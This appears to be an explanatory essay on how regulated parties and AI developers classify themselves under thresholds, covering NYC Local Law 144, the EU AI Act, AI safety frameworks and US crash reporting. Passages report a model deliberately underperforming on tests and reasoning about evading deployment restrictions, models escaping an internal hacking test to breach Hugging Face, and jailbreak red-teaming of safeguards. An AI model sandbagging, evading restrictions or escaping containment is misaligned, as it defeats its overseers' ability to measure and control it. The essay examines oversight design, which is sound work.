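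New York City's Local Law 144, which the city began enforcing in July 2023, covers software that scores, classifies or recommends candidates for jobs and promotions. It sets no numerical threshold for coverage. An employer may use such a tool only if an independent auditor has tested it for bias by race and sex within the past year. The employer must publish a summary of the results and notify candidates who live in the city. Violations cost between $500 and $1,500 each.

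The law applies to tools that "substantially assist or replace" human discretion. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which enforces the law, defined this phrase narrowly. A tool counts only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives the output more weight than any other criterion, or lets it overrule conclusions drawn from other factors, including human judgement.

Suppose 1,000 people apply for a job. Software scores them all, and the employer's policy gives equal weight to the score, the applicant's experience and a recruiter's reading of the CV. The score does not outweigh the other criteria, so the law does not apply. But the recruiter has time to read only 50 CVs and starts with the highest scores, so in practice the software has rejected the other 950 applicants. An outsider who saw only the policy would not know this, and the employer can sincerely believe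 that a human makes the decisions.

For *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024), an early check of the law, 155 student investigators looked for the required documents from 391 employers. They found bias audits from 18 (4.6%) and notices to candidates from 13.

About 95% of the employers published no audit, but many of them may have had nothing to publish, so this doesn't show that they were all breaking the law. This is the "null compliance" that Bommasani and colleagues warned California about. With 18 audits published, the compliance rate would be 46% if a tenth of the 391 employers used covered tools and 9% if half did.

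In the audits that employers did publish, almost all the impact ratios were above 0.8. An impact ratio is one group's selection rate divided by that of the group selected most often, so if a tool advances 30% of men and 21% of women, the ratio for women is 0.7. US employment regulators have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign. The tools may have been fair, but an employer with a poor result could also decide that the law did not cover its tool and publish nothing. The published audits are therefore weak evidence about the other tools.

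### What the state's auditors found

The New York State Comptroller's *Enforcement of Local Law 144*, an audit published in December 2025, examined the department that enforces the law rather than the employers. The department relied mainly on complaints and had received only two about hiring software. When the auditors placed test calls about hiring software to the city's 311 hotline, 75% never reached the department.

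Even a perfect hotline would probably have produced few complaints. Candidates learn that software has scored them mainly through the notice the law requires, and an employer that considers its tool exempt does not send one. The candidates with the strongest reason to complain therefore often don't know that software scored them.

The department had also reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The Comptroller's auditors reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 instances of potential non-compliance. Thirty-two companies are too few to estimate a rate for the city, but the comparison supports what Wright and colleagues could only suspect, that some employers who published no audit may have been required to publish one. The law and the companies were the same in both reviews, so the result depended heavily on who did the reviewing.

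Self-classification is sensible in that an employer knows how it uses its software much better than a city official does. A definition that covered every tool with any influence on hiring would include keyword searches and spreadsheets, and if officials had to classify each tool before an employer could use it, they would have little time left for the harmful ones. Tax authorities also let people assess themselves, but taxpayers must file a return that an inspector can check, while Local Law 144 requires no filing from an employer that decides it is exempt.

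### The AI Act's exemption

European legislators gave companies a similar decision but attached a record to it. The AI Act lists eight sensitive areas, including employment, education and law enforcement, and treats the AI uses it names in those areas as "high-risk". Providers of high-risk systems must manage risks, keep logs and allow for human oversight. Article 6(3) exempts a system that poses no significant risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, provided it does at least one of the following:

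- performs a narrow procedural task
- improves the result of work that a human has already completed
- detects patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, without replacing or influencing the human assessment unless a human properly reviews it
- performs a preparatory task for an assessment

The provider decides whether its system qualifies. Software that copies employment dates from CVs into a table probably qualifies, but software that summarises interviews for a recruiter is harder to classify. Its provider could call the summary preparatory, even though leaving out an applicant's best answer may determine who gets the job.

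One exception makes the European rule much stricter than New York's. A system that profiles people, which means automatically using personal data to evaluate things such as their work performance or behaviour, is always high-risk. The software that scored 1,000 applicants would very likely count as profiling, however little weight the employer gave its scores. A provider could not avoid this classification by stating in its instructions that a human makes the final decision.

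For other systems, Article 6(4) requires the provider to write down its reasons before putting the system on the market and to show them to national authorities on request. The original Act also required the provider to register the system in an EU database, stating the condition it relied on and briefly summarizing its grounds. If an authority finds that a provider misclassified a system to avoid the rules, it can fine the provider.

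In November 2025, the European Commission proposed abolishing this entry as part of the "digital omnibus", a package of amendments to the EU's digital laws. It described the change as "reducing the registration burden" for systems whose tasks are not high-risk. Providers would still have had to write down their reasons, but an authority could have asked for them only after finding the system some other way. Governments and the European Parliament did not accept the deletion, and the compromise they announced in May 2026 reinstated the duty to register, according to the Council of the EU.

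The omnibus also postponed the high-risk rules for areas such as employment from August 2026 to December 2027. The amended Act takes full effect in 2028, according to the European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026). It will therefore be some time before anyone can tell how often providers claim the exemption or how good their reasons are.

### Why a missing register hides the gaming

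Researchers found clustering below the merger threshold because they could count deals on both sides of it. Self-classification provides no scale on which exempt systems could cluster, and without a register, investigators have no list of those systems. An organisation that wrongly declares itself exempt is therefore missing from the data, as a relabelled case is. Investigators have to find each system themselves, as the students in New York tried to do from employers' public websites.

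A register lets an authority check how providers classify their systems. If providers of recruitment software registered 400 exempt systems and only ten high-risk ones, the authority would have good reason to read the 400 explanations. It could compare a provider's entry with its advertising, and ask why the provider tells customers that a tool registered as merely "preparing" decisions will choose their best candidates. It could also draw a random sample and publish the share of wrong classifications, which nobody can calculate for Local Law 144. If the New York employers had been required to file even a one-line explanation of why the law did not apply to them, Wright and colleagues could have checked the explanations of the 373 that published no audit.

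A register would still miss some cases. A provider that ignores the duty to register is as hard to find as before, and the AI Act keeps entries on law enforcement, migration and border control in a non-public section. The entry also records what the provider intends the system to do, but an employer may buy a tool registered as preparatory and let it make the decisions. Only someone who sees how the employer uses the tool could tell.

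## Capability thresholds that AI developers set for themselves

Employers in New York decide whether Local Law 144 covers their software, but they must apply a definition that the city wrote. Developers of the most capable AI models write the definitions as well as apply them. SB 53 requires large developers to follow the capability thresholds they publish, but each developer designs and runs the tests and decides what the results mean.

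Companies set out these thresholds in documents called safety frameworks. Anthropic published the first in September 2023. By March 2026, 11 other companies had followed, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an assessment by Williams and Freund for the blog of GovAI, a research organisation.

### How a model reaches a threshold

Under OpenAI's framework, a model has "High" cybersecurity capability if it removes existing bottlenecks to large-scale hacking. It could do this by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or by automating the search for useful software flaws and ways to exploit them. No single test measures this capability. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), the company studied past cyberattacks that caused severe harm, concluded that each had required three skills, and chose a test for each skill. The card compares GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming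 model OpenAI released in February 2026, with its predecessor.

| Skill | Test | GPT-5.2-Codex | GPT-5.3-Codex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding advanced ways to break in | Professional-level hacking puzzles | About the same | About the same |
| Working consistently | Exploiting flaws in real web applications | 87% | 90% |
| Carrying out a whole attack | 15 simulated networks | 53% | 80% |

OpenAI treats passing all three tests as necessary but not sufficient for a High rating. Earlier models had fallen short on at least one, and an internal advisory group and the company's leaders had agreed that those models were below the threshold. GPT-5.3-Codex was the first to pass all three. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the model had reached High capability, but it applied the safeguards because it could no longer rule that out.

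The simulated networks show how much a model's result depends on who designs the test. Four of the 15 networks were new. GPT-5.2-Codex passed eight of the 11 older ones, or 73%, but failed all four new ones, which lowered its score to 53%. The new networks were probably an improvement, since they tested skills such as evading a defender's monitoring. But if the pass mark stays the same, every hard task a developer adds makes the threshold harder to reach. Other choices make it easier to reach. OpenAI counted a network as passed if the model succeeded in any of 16 attempts, and in its internal assessments it counts a refusal to answer as a success, so that a model's reluctance does not hide its ability. Even so, scores are less reliable when a model can recognise a test. Apollo Research found that GPT-5.3-Codex sometimes underperformed deliberately and reasoned about avoiding restrictions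 on its deployment.

The developer also judges whether its safeguards are good enough. Testers spent 1,375 hours looking for universal jailbreaks, techniques that reliably defeat a safeguard, in OpenAI's system and found six. The UK's AI Security Institute developed another in about ten hours. OpenAI concluded that the remaining risk was acceptable because jailbreaks were hard to find and it could still detect and ban people who used them. It published all of these results, but nobody outside the company had to agree with its conclusion.

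### What a High rating required

The Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 with this release. OpenAI's framework requires special safeguards for models with high cybersecurity risk, meant to prevent a model from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding what it can do (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*). The Midas Project said OpenAI had rated the model High and released it without these safeguards.

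OpenAI replied that the safeguards were not yet required. In a note in the system card, it called the framework's wording "ambiguous" and said the wording could give the impression that any internal use of a model rated High required safeguards, "regardless of long range autonomy capabilities". OpenAI said it had meant to require them only when High cybersecurity capability occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently over long periods. It promised to make this explicit in a future version of the framework. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, wrote on X that the wording did not look ambiguous to him.

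The Midas Project's reading requires safeguards when one condition is met, while OpenAI's requires them only when two are met. The additional condition, long-range autonomy, was also much harder to assess. OpenAI acknowledged that it had no robust tests or threshold for it and had relied on proxies, such as a public test of command-line work. So on OpenAI's reading, the safeguards depended on a model reaching a level that the company had not yet defined.

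OpenAI also applied a different burden of proof to each condition. It rated the model High in cybersecurity because it could not rule out that level of capability. For autonomy, it relied on the absence of evidence, saying that the model "did not demonstrate" the ability in proxy tests and that internal experts agreed. Under the standard it used for cybersecurity, OpenAI would have had to show that the model lacked the ability.

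The evidence on autonomy was mixed. OpenAI's own system card says that GPT-5.3-Codex's performance on the simulated networks suggests "improved long-horizon autonomy". The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation saw the model make progress on difficult hacking tasks for tens of hours. The Midas Project added that OpenAI's previous, weaker model already led global rankings for completing tasks autonomously. But GPT-5.3-Codex solved none of the challenges in an outside test of planning and carrying out multi-stage attacks. A model that is more autonomous than its predecessor may also still be unable to sabotage a company's research unnoticed.

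Whether OpenAI had met its own standard depended on which reading was correct. OpenAI had monitored internal use of its coding models for five months and thought the results indicated that GPT-5.3-Codex was unlikely to act against its instructions. But the monitoring happened after the fact, and OpenAI said the monitoring could not prevent harm in the way a formal report on safeguards for internal use would require. If the Midas Project was right, such safeguards were already due.

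In February, the California Attorney General's office would not confirm or deny that it was investigating the case. Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project called the alleged violation "especially embarrassing" because SB 53 demands so little. A developer can choose its own plan and change it when necessary, as long as it does not violate the plan or lie about it. This gives developers a reason to write vaguely, since a precise promise is easier to break. Courts often interpret an ambiguous contract against the party that wrote it, but it is unclear whether they would do the same with a safety framework.

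The dispute concerned a real danger. Five months later, other OpenAI models escaped from an internal hacking test and broke into Hugging Face. Nobody knows whether the disputed safeguards would have stopped them, but the framework already allowed for the possibility that a model skilled at hacking might be dangerous before any customer used it.

A numerical threshold can prevent arguments over wording. xAI, which develops the Grok models, set a limit of 50% on a model's dishonesty rate in MASK, a test of whether a model will lie under pressure about things it otherwise gets right. This limit is easy to apply but not demanding, since a model that lied in 49 of 100 cases would pass. It also does not distinguish between lies about trivial matters and lies about the model's own safety tests.

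### How Anthropic's thresholds moved

Under Anthropic's original *Responsible Scaling Policy*, the company would pause development and deployment if a model reached a threshold before the matching safeguards were ready. Under version 2.2, from May 2025, it could deploy a model only if the model's abilities were "sufficiently far away" from the thresholds or the required safeguards were in place.

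The thresholds changed often. The 2023 policy had one for a model's ability to copy itself and survive without human help. In October 2024, Anthropic turned this into a checkpoint that would lead to more testing but not automatically to stricter safeguards, because it had concluded that the ability, at the level it first chose, did not justify them. It also stopped naming its tests in advance and extended the interval between assessments from three months to six. In its published history of the policy, Anthropic (2026) acknowledges that it had finished one round of tests three days late under the old rules and had left out some basic techniques for getting the best performance from a model.

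In May 2025, Anthropic narrowed the security standard for its next level of safeguards, ASL-3, so that the standard no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders. It activated the ASL-3 safeguards the same month. The company argued that the main danger came from many people using an unguarded model, and that the few employees able to steal one added little to that danger.

Anthropic gave a reason for each change, and a developer that finds a threshold in the wrong place should move it. But developers tend to make such corrections when models are approaching a threshold, because that is when people examine it closely. A company that wanted to avoid a threshold would move it at the same time, so outsiders have difficulty telling correction from avoidance.

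The threshold for automating AI research has changed the most. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic said that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached "AI R&D-4", the ability to do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher at the company. But it said ruling this out was becoming "increasingly difficult" and required more subjective judgements than it would like. Two weeks later, Anthropic removed that threshold in version 3.0 of its policy and kept only a higher one.

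| Date | Version | What would meet the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | 2.1 | Automating entry-level AI research (AI R&D-4) or dramatically accelerating AI progress (AI R&D-5) |
| February 2026 | 3.0 | Compressing two years of 2018–2024 AI progress into one |
| April 2026 | 3.1 | Doubling the rate at which AI capabilities improve, as distinct from doubling researchers' productivity |
| July 2026 | 3.4 | The same, but not if AI merely makes up for a slowdown with other causes |

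AI R&D-4 would have required Anthropic to produce a case explaining how it had reduced the risks from models with goals of their own. The company had already decided to publish reports on the risk of sabotage without waiting for a model to reach the threshold, so it gave up less than the table suggests.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) explains the current threshold with an example. Suppose that better algorithms and more computing normally improve models each year by as much as a ninefold increase in computing would. Doubling the rate of progress would mean fitting two years of this improvement into one, an 81-fold increase. To meet the threshold, the rate must be double both the rate Anthropic would expect without much help from AI and the fastest rate it has observed over several model generations without such help. If other causes slowed progress to threefold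 a year and AI brought it back to ninefold, AI would have doubled the rate, but progress would still not meet the threshold.

Anthropic's reason is that the threshold should mark the point where AI starts to continually accelerate its own improvement, and a steady pace is little evidence of that. The company acknowledges that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize". A model can meet it in only one other way, by being able to replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost.

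### Why Anthropic dropped the promise to pause

Version 3.0 also removed the commitment to pause. Anthropic now separates what it will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do. For example, it promises to maintain its ASL-3 safeguards but only recommends security strong enough to stop hackers backed by most governments. It added a Frontier Safety Roadmap, which sets public but non-binding goals, and a Risk Report every three to six months, which assesses the overall danger from its models and explains why Anthropic is continuing.

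In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky (2026), who led the rewrite, argues that the old policy distorted Anthropic's judgement. The next safeguards would have had to protect models from state-backed attackers. He says Anthropic's leaders thought their models might well reach the relevant thresholds within two years, but he saw no way to have the protection ready by then without something like a pause, possibly for years. Declaring that a model had crossed a threshold could therefore have been extremely damaging. He felt "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems to lack relevant capabilities", though he does not believe that Anthropic made any unreasonable decisions.

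Most results near a capability threshold are ambiguous, and the more a company would lose by crossing the threshold, the more of those results it would like to read as falling short. The same incentive leads people to shrink projects to avoid a $200,000 review.

Karnofsky also doubts that a pause by one company would do much good. He expects some competitors to treat it as an opportunity. He does not expect it to alarm governments, because of what he calls a "grey zone", in which a company can no longer show that a risk is low but cannot yet convince people that it is high. A company that paused in this zone might seem to be raising a false alarm. Anthropic activated ASL-3 when it could no longer show that the risk of its models helping novices make weapons was low. More than nine months later, after a well-funded randomised trial, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high.

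He proposes making the consequences of missing a safety goal mild enough for the company to be honest about its results. He wants the goals to be ambitious but achievable, with embarrassment as the main penalty for missing them. He cites Anthropic's safeguards against jailbreaks as evidence that this can work. They needed cooperation from many busy teams, and he believes the company would not have achieved them without a public target. But this happened under the old policy, when missing the target could still have stopped a release, so it is unclear how much of the effort came from the target and how much from the risk of a blocked release.

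Critics thought Anthropic had broken its word. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of Karnofsky's essay recalled that in almost every conversation about the policy, Anthropic employees had called it an explicit commitment and invited others to hold the company to it. Karnofsky accepts that Anthropic bears responsibility for that impression. He points out that the company could always revise the policy, and that earlier versions let it relax its safeguards if competitors did not adopt similar ones.

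Williams and Freund disliked the new version at first but came to see it more favourably. They had never thought a pause likely, and they prefer an honest account of a company's limits to a promise it will not keep. They also value the Risk Reports because these cover models that only Anthropic's staff use. They worry most that Anthropic has become more likely to deploy models with unacceptable risks, and that other companies will cite its example to justify weakening their own promises without publishing anything in return. They argue that a company that blames competition for its choices should press harder for regulation. In November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive proposed a law on risk assessment, testing and auditing in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026).

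They still object that Anthropic sets its own goals, assesses its own progress and decides what to leave out of its reports. In their words, it is still "grading its own homework", because independent review is mandatory only under narrow conditions.

### When an outsider must review a Risk Report

Under version 3.4, Anthropic must obtain an external review of a Risk Report only if both of these conditions hold:

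- the report covers a "highly capable" model, meaning one that Anthropic concludes has crossed the threshold for automating AI research
- the public version is "significantly redacted", meaning that it omits so much important information that readers cannot meaningfully judge whether they agree with it

The redaction condition is fairly easy to meet. The chief executive, the officer responsible for the policy, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust (an independent body that helps choose the board) can each decide that a report satisfies it. The condition also makes sense, because outsiders can evaluate a complete report without a special review.

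The capability condition is more troublesome. Outsiders would most want to check a report about a model that Anthropic places just below the threshold, but such a report does not require a review, however much Anthropic removes from it. Outside review is guaranteed only after Anthropic itself concludes that a model has crossed the threshold.

Neither of Anthropic's Risk Reports from February and August 2026 appears to have met the capability condition. In February, Anthropic had just said that its newest model was below even the old, lower threshold. The August report put the acceleration of progress below the threshold of a factor of two. METR reviewed the sections on automated research in both reports anyway. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the August models had already crossed the threshold.

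Since version 3.2 took effect on 29 April 2026, the Trust has been able to request an external review of all or part of any Risk Report, regardless of the model's abilities or how complete the public version is. The review may be public or private, and the Trust must approve the reviewers, who must have no financial interest in Anthropic. This power is a real backstop because it does not depend on the capability threshold. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* says the Trust had not used it for the August report and urges it to do so next time. A private review, however, would not inform the public.

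On 10 November 2026, Anthropic announced in a securities filing that it had met the automated-research threshold. It based this decision on "what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress", according to the filing as quoted in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026). The day before the filing, Anthropic had published a system card for its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, in which it said it did not think the model had met the threshold, though it was uncertain.

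These statements are compatible, because the threshold can be met through either the ability of a single model or the pace of progress across many. But the review rule refers to a model that crosses the threshold. If Anthropic has met it only through its pace of progress, the next Risk Report might not cover any "highly capable" model. Read literally, the policy would then not require an external review, even though the company has announced that it met the threshold.

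Other parts of the policy suggest the opposite. The policy says the threshold is meant to reflect the definition of "highly capable" models, and its summary of what Anthropic will do at this threshold includes externally reviewed Risk Reports. But a footnote says the summary adds nothing to the commitments made elsewhere. Anthropic could settle the question by revising one sentence. It told investors it was still "evaluating the implications" of meeting the threshold. Version 3.4 was still in force when the company updated its policy page on 2 December (Anthropic, 2026).

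The announcement gives some support to Karnofsky's argument, because Anthropic declared a threshold met on the basis of a forecast, at a time when doing so no longer required a pause. The policy's wording helped, since it covers a doubling that the company expects as well as one it observes. That avoids some of the delay of a lagging indicator such as bank capital, and Anthropic had acknowledged in an earlier filing that it had noticed a previous acceleration only afterwards. But the announcement came in a document for investors, shortly before the company planned to sell shares to the public, so its lawyers had good reasons to disclose the change whatever the safety policy required. Zinner also points out that the public cannot see the forecasts behind the decision.

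### Classifying a model before there is proof

Developers sometimes add safeguards before they have to. OpenAI did so with GPT-5.3-Codex, and Anthropic with ASL-3, when they could not rule out that a model was dangerous. A company interested only in avoiding its thresholds could have used the same uncertainty as an excuse to wait.

These decisions had drawbacks. OpenAI set the monitor that screens conversations about hacking to catch as many dangerous exchanges as possible. On a deliberately difficult set of examples, only 24% of the responses it flagged should have been flagged. Some legitimate security researchers therefore had to verify their identity or put up with blocked answers. Still, neither company had to withhold its model, and both could afford the safeguards and continue to sell to almost everyone. The two cases show that developers will classify a model cautiously when the consequence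 is moderate, as Karnofsky would predict, but they provide little evidence of what developers would do if the consequence were a long pause.

A cautious classification also does not guarantee that safeguards are always on. According to *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (Constantin, 2026), Anthropic disclosed in its August report that filters against help with biological weapons had been off for 133 million exchanges with contractors over 11 months. The company also downgraded its February assessment. A new requirement in version 3 of the policy probably contributed to the disclosure, because each Risk Report must now describe where safeguards departed from what the previous one had said.

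OpenAI made a more expensive decision when it shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model fell short of internal standards in alignment tests, which examine whether a model behaves as its developer intends (Reuters, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, September 2026). Withholding a finished model means giving up revenue and letting competitors move ahead, so this is much stronger evidence that a developer's own tests can constrain it.

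OpenAI's decision to hold back one model does not contradict Karnofsky's view that no leading company will pause development by itself, since OpenAI could continue working on others. The decision also came two months after the Hugging Face breach, when another badly behaved model would have been especially damaging to the company. Because OpenAI set the standards and ran the tests, outsiders know about the model that failed but cannot tell how close earlier models came to failing, or whether the company would have made the same decision if the breach had not happened.

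## Trigger designs that are harder to game

A developer that writes its own threshold, runs the tests and interprets the results has many ways to avoid crossing it. Lawmakers can block some of them by designing the trigger differently. Each design has a drawback, usually more false alarms or less certainty about who must do what.

### Alternative conditions

A rule that opens a review when any one of its conditions is met is harder to game than a rule that requires all of them, because an organisation has to keep every measure inside its limit to avoid the review, instead of just one. Adjusting one measurement or relabelling a few cases is therefore much less likely to work. US bank capital rules and the federal order on crashes of automated vehicles both require only one condition to be met.

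Requiring fewer conditions produces more false alarms. In the earlier example, four independent conditions each hold in 70% of serious cases and 20% of harmless ones. A rule can require any one of them, any two, any three, or all four.

| Conditions that must hold | Serious cases reviewed | Harmless cases reviewed |
|---|---|---|
| All four | 24% | 0.2% |
| Any three | 65% | 3% |
| Any two | 92% | 18% |
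| Any one | 99% | 59% |

Requiring any two of the four conditions is better than relying on a single one, which would catch only 70% of serious cases and still open reviews in 20% of harmless ones. The advantage shrinks if the conditions tend to be met together, as conditions based on different measures of a bank's capital do.

### Near misses and graduated duties

If near misses can trigger a review, a company can't avoid one by arguing about how serious the harm was. British workplace safety law lists "dangerous occurrences", such as the collapse of a crane, that employers must report even if nobody is hurt. For a fault that injures someone one time in 20, such a rule could open a review at the first occurrence instead of, on average, the twentieth. It would also produce about 20 times as many reports, so it is practical only if most of them require very little work.

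Lawmakers can therefore attach light duties to a low threshold and heavy duties to a high one. In the earlier example of a regulator that oversees 1,000 AI systems, ten of them dangerous, the low threshold flags nine dangerous systems and 198 harmless ones. Suppose each flagged system first gets a $10,000 check, which clears 90% of the harmless systems but also wrongly clears one dangerous one. That leaves 28 systems for a full review at $200,000 each.

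| Approach | Full reviews | Total cost | Dangerous systems found |
|---|---|---|---|
| High threshold, full review | 14 | $2.8 million | 4 |
| Low threshold, full review | 207 | $41.4 million | 9 |
| Low threshold, check first | 28 | $7.7 million | 8 |

The result depends heavily on how good the check is. If it cleared half of the dangerous systems, the regulator would find four or five of them. That is little better than it would do with the high threshold, and it would cost more than twice as much.

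Graduated duties also give organisations less reason to stop just short of a threshold, because crossing it no longer brings the full burden at once. Mehta (2026), in *Macro-Prudential AI Governance*, develops this idea for models that developers use internally. The proposal borrows from the Basel III banking rules, under which a bank needs more capital as its assets become riskier. Safeguards such as network isolation and independent audits would increase with a model's "effective compute-at-risk":

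*ECAR = C × A × R*

*C* is the model's effective training compute. *A* is its autonomy score and *R* is its reach score, based on how many systems and users it could affect. Both scores run from 0 to 1, where 1 is the highest level in the industry. The basic level of safeguards would depend on measurements taken over weeks to a few quarters, so a last-minute adjustment would make little difference. A worrying result on a test of dangerous capabilities could still tighten the controls immediately.

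Multiplying training compute, autonomy and reach has a weakness: a model in a sealed test environment has almost no reach, so it scores very low however capable it is. Mehta deals with this by setting a minimum reach for highly capable models. The Hugging Face breach shows why that matters, since OpenAI's models were supposed to be in a closed environment. A model with training compute of 10^26 FLOP, autonomy of 0.9 and reach of 0.001 would score 9 × 10^22, but a minimum reach of 0.1 would raise its score to 9 × 10^24. Someone still has to estimate autonomy and reach, and a developer could lower a model's score as much by arguing its autonomy rating down from 0.8 to 0.4 as by halving its training compute.

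### Reversing the burden of proof

When a regulator has to prove that a model is dangerous, a company benefits from ambiguous results and from tests it never ran. If safeguards instead apply unless the company can rule out the danger, the company has a reason to investigate. OpenAI and Anthropic have voluntarily treated some of their own models this way. The AI Act reverses the burden by law for models above its compute threshold. According to the law firm Quinn Emanuel, a provider can contest the classification by showing that its model lacks high-impact capabilities.

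Ruling out a danger can take an enormous amount of testing. Suppose a developer must show, with 95% confidence, that its model fails dangerously in less than a share *p* of cases. Even if the model never fails in testing, the number of tests *n* must satisfy:

*(1 − p)^n ≤ 0.05, so n ≈ 3/p*

A developer needs about 300 tests without a failure to rule out a failure rate of one in 100, and about 300,000 to rule out a rate of one in 100,000. If each test takes an expert an hour, 300,000 tests are roughly 150 years of work for one person. A legislature that puts the burden of proof on developers therefore has to say what level of risk is acceptable, or the rule will hold back harmless models along with dangerous ones.

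Even when the burden of proof is reversed, a developer that can choose its own tests will be tempted to choose ones that its model passes.

### Ignoring splits and labels

The EU's Digital Markets Act places special duties on "gatekeepers", very large online platforms. It presumes that a company is a gatekeeper if it meets several conditions, including having a service with at least 45 million monthly users and 10,000 yearly business users in the EU. Article 13 forbids companies to "segment, divide, subdivide, fragment or split" a service to get around these thresholds.

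In 2023, Apple argued that Safari was three separate browsers, for iPhones, iPads and Macs, and that only the iPhone version was large enough to be covered by the law. The European Commission treated them as one browser because they served the same purpose on every device. It did not have to prove that Apple was trying to avoid the law. A good definition of the unit being measured can therefore make an anti-avoidance clause unnecessary.

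A clause that depends on a person's purpose is harder to apply. American banks must report cash transactions of more than $10,000, and it is a crime to break up a deposit to avoid the report, even if the money is legal. In *Ratzlaf v. United States* (1994), the Supreme Court ruled that prosecutors also had to prove the defendant knew that breaking up the deposit was illegal. Congress removed that requirement the same year, but prosecutors must still show the person meant to avoid the report.

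The offence, known as structuring, has also hurt people whose money was legal. In 2017, the US Treasury's inspector general for tax administration examined a sample of cases in which the tax authorities had seized money over suspected structuring. In about nine out of ten, the money came from legal sources. Congress restricted such seizures in 2019.

An AI law could forbid developers to divide training between models to stay under a compute threshold. But officials could rarely prove why a company had distilled one model from another. Adding up the compute of related models regardless of motive would be much easier to enforce, although it would also cover companies that weren't trying to avoid the rule.

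A trigger is harder to evade by relabelling if it is defined by what a system does. Horiuchi (2026), in *Governing Mental-State Inference*, gives the example of an employer who receives a score describing an applicant as emotionally unstable. A law on neural data may apply if the score comes from a device that reads brain signals, but may not if software infers it from the applicant's online posts. Horiuchi would cover any technology that produces such a judgement about an identifiable person, if someone treats the judgement as evidence of how that person thinks or feels. A provider could not avoid the rule by calling the score "engagement" or "risk". Officials would have to examine how each system is used, which is more work than reading its label. Horiuchi also acknowledges that nobody has tested the scheme in practice.

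### The US crash-reporting order

In June 2021, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator, ordered companies to report certain crashes involving automated driving systems, which do all the driving under at least some conditions. The order also covers driver-assistance systems such as Tesla's Autopilot, which can steer, accelerate and brake while a human driver supervises.

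NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), the current version, covers a crash if the driving automation system was active at any time from 30 seconds before the crash until the crash ended. Switching the system off at the last moment therefore doesn't avoid a report, and even a failed attempt to switch it on during that period counts. The crash must also have at least one serious result from a list that includes a death, a trip to hospital, an inflated airbag and a collision with a pedestrian or cyclist.

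The best evidence for this rule is NHTSA's *Autopilot & First Responder Scenes* (2022), which examined 16 crashes in which Teslas hit emergency or road maintenance vehicles. On average, Autopilot gave up control less than one second before impact. A rule that asked only whether the system was on at the moment of impact could have missed many of these crashes. NHTSA published the finding a year after the original order, so it did not prompt the rule. The finding also doesn't show that Tesla designed Autopilot to avoid reports, since a system may hand back control because it has reached the limit of what it can handle.

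This is better evidence for having a window than for making it 30 seconds long. Aurora, a developer of self-driving technology, asked for a five-second window, which would still have covered a system that switched off one second before impact. NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities; Submission to the Office of Management and Budget* (2021) rejected the request because a shorter window could hide safety defects and would hardly reduce the work. NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities; Submission to the Office of Management and Budget* (2026) gives a fuller justification, which is that drivers need time to take over and may be confused about whether they or the system are in control.

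NHTSA's later analysis of Autopilot crashes gives this some support. In 59 of 109 crashes, the hazard was visible for at least five seconds, so a driver could have taken over more than five seconds before impact and still crashed. But in 82% of 135 incidents, the driver braked less than a second before the crash or not at all, so early takeovers were probably uncommon.

A long reporting window includes crashes the system had nothing to do with, for example when a driver switches it off and hits a cyclist 25 seconds later. This is a minor problem because reports are quick to file. NHTSA estimates that each takes about two hours and that the whole industry will spend 19,208 hours a year on 9,574 reports and updates.

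Under NHTSA's crash-reporting requirements, companies can't delay a report by investigating first. The duty begins when they receive information about a crash from any source, including the news, whether or not they have verified it. In 2021, industry groups asked for a narrower definition. NHTSA refused because it wanted to hear of crashes before companies spent "some indeterminate amount of time" checking them, and a company that disputes the facts can say so in its report. Under SB 53, by contrast, a developer needs some evidence for every element of the definition before it has to report.

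A company can't report a crash it doesn't know about. According to Consumer Reports' *CR Comments to NHTSA on Crash Reporting for Automated Driving Systems*, Ford learned of a fatal crash in San Antonio from social media two weeks later, and of another in Philadelphia after a month, when federal investigators called. Ford was collecting data from its cars to evaluate its driver-assistance system, but had not designed the collection to transmit crash data. Consumer Reports wants companies to be responsible for identifying any crash they have the technical ability to detect.

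Late reports are another problem. In August 2025, NHTSA opened an audit of Tesla after finding that the company had submitted numerous crash reports several months or more after the crashes (NHTSA, *Compliance with Standing General Order 2021-01 Reporting Requirements*, 2025). Tesla blamed a data collection fault, which it said it had fixed.

### What the 2025 amendment changed

The 30-second rule survived the amendment that took effect in June 2025, but NHTSA loosened several other parts of the order.

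| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Driver-assistance crash in which a vehicle needs towing, with no other serious result | Report | No report |
| Minor crash of an automated driving system | Report any damage | Report damage above $1,000, or any damage if the vehicle crashed alone or struck something |
| Deadline for the most serious crashes | One day | Five days |
| Month with nothing to report | Confirm this to NHTSA | No report |

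The first change mostly benefited Tesla, which had filed 86% of the driver-assistance reports. According to Center for Auto Safety's *Revised Crash Reporting Rules Ease Burden on Tesla, Raise Safety Concerns*, 240 of Tesla's 2,030 reported crashes (about 12%) would no longer be reportable. NHTSA said in a statement published by Carrier Management (2025) that it kept the towing condition for automated driving systems because they have no driver, so "stronger safety protocols are needed". It also says it kept the report types that had been most useful in its investigations.

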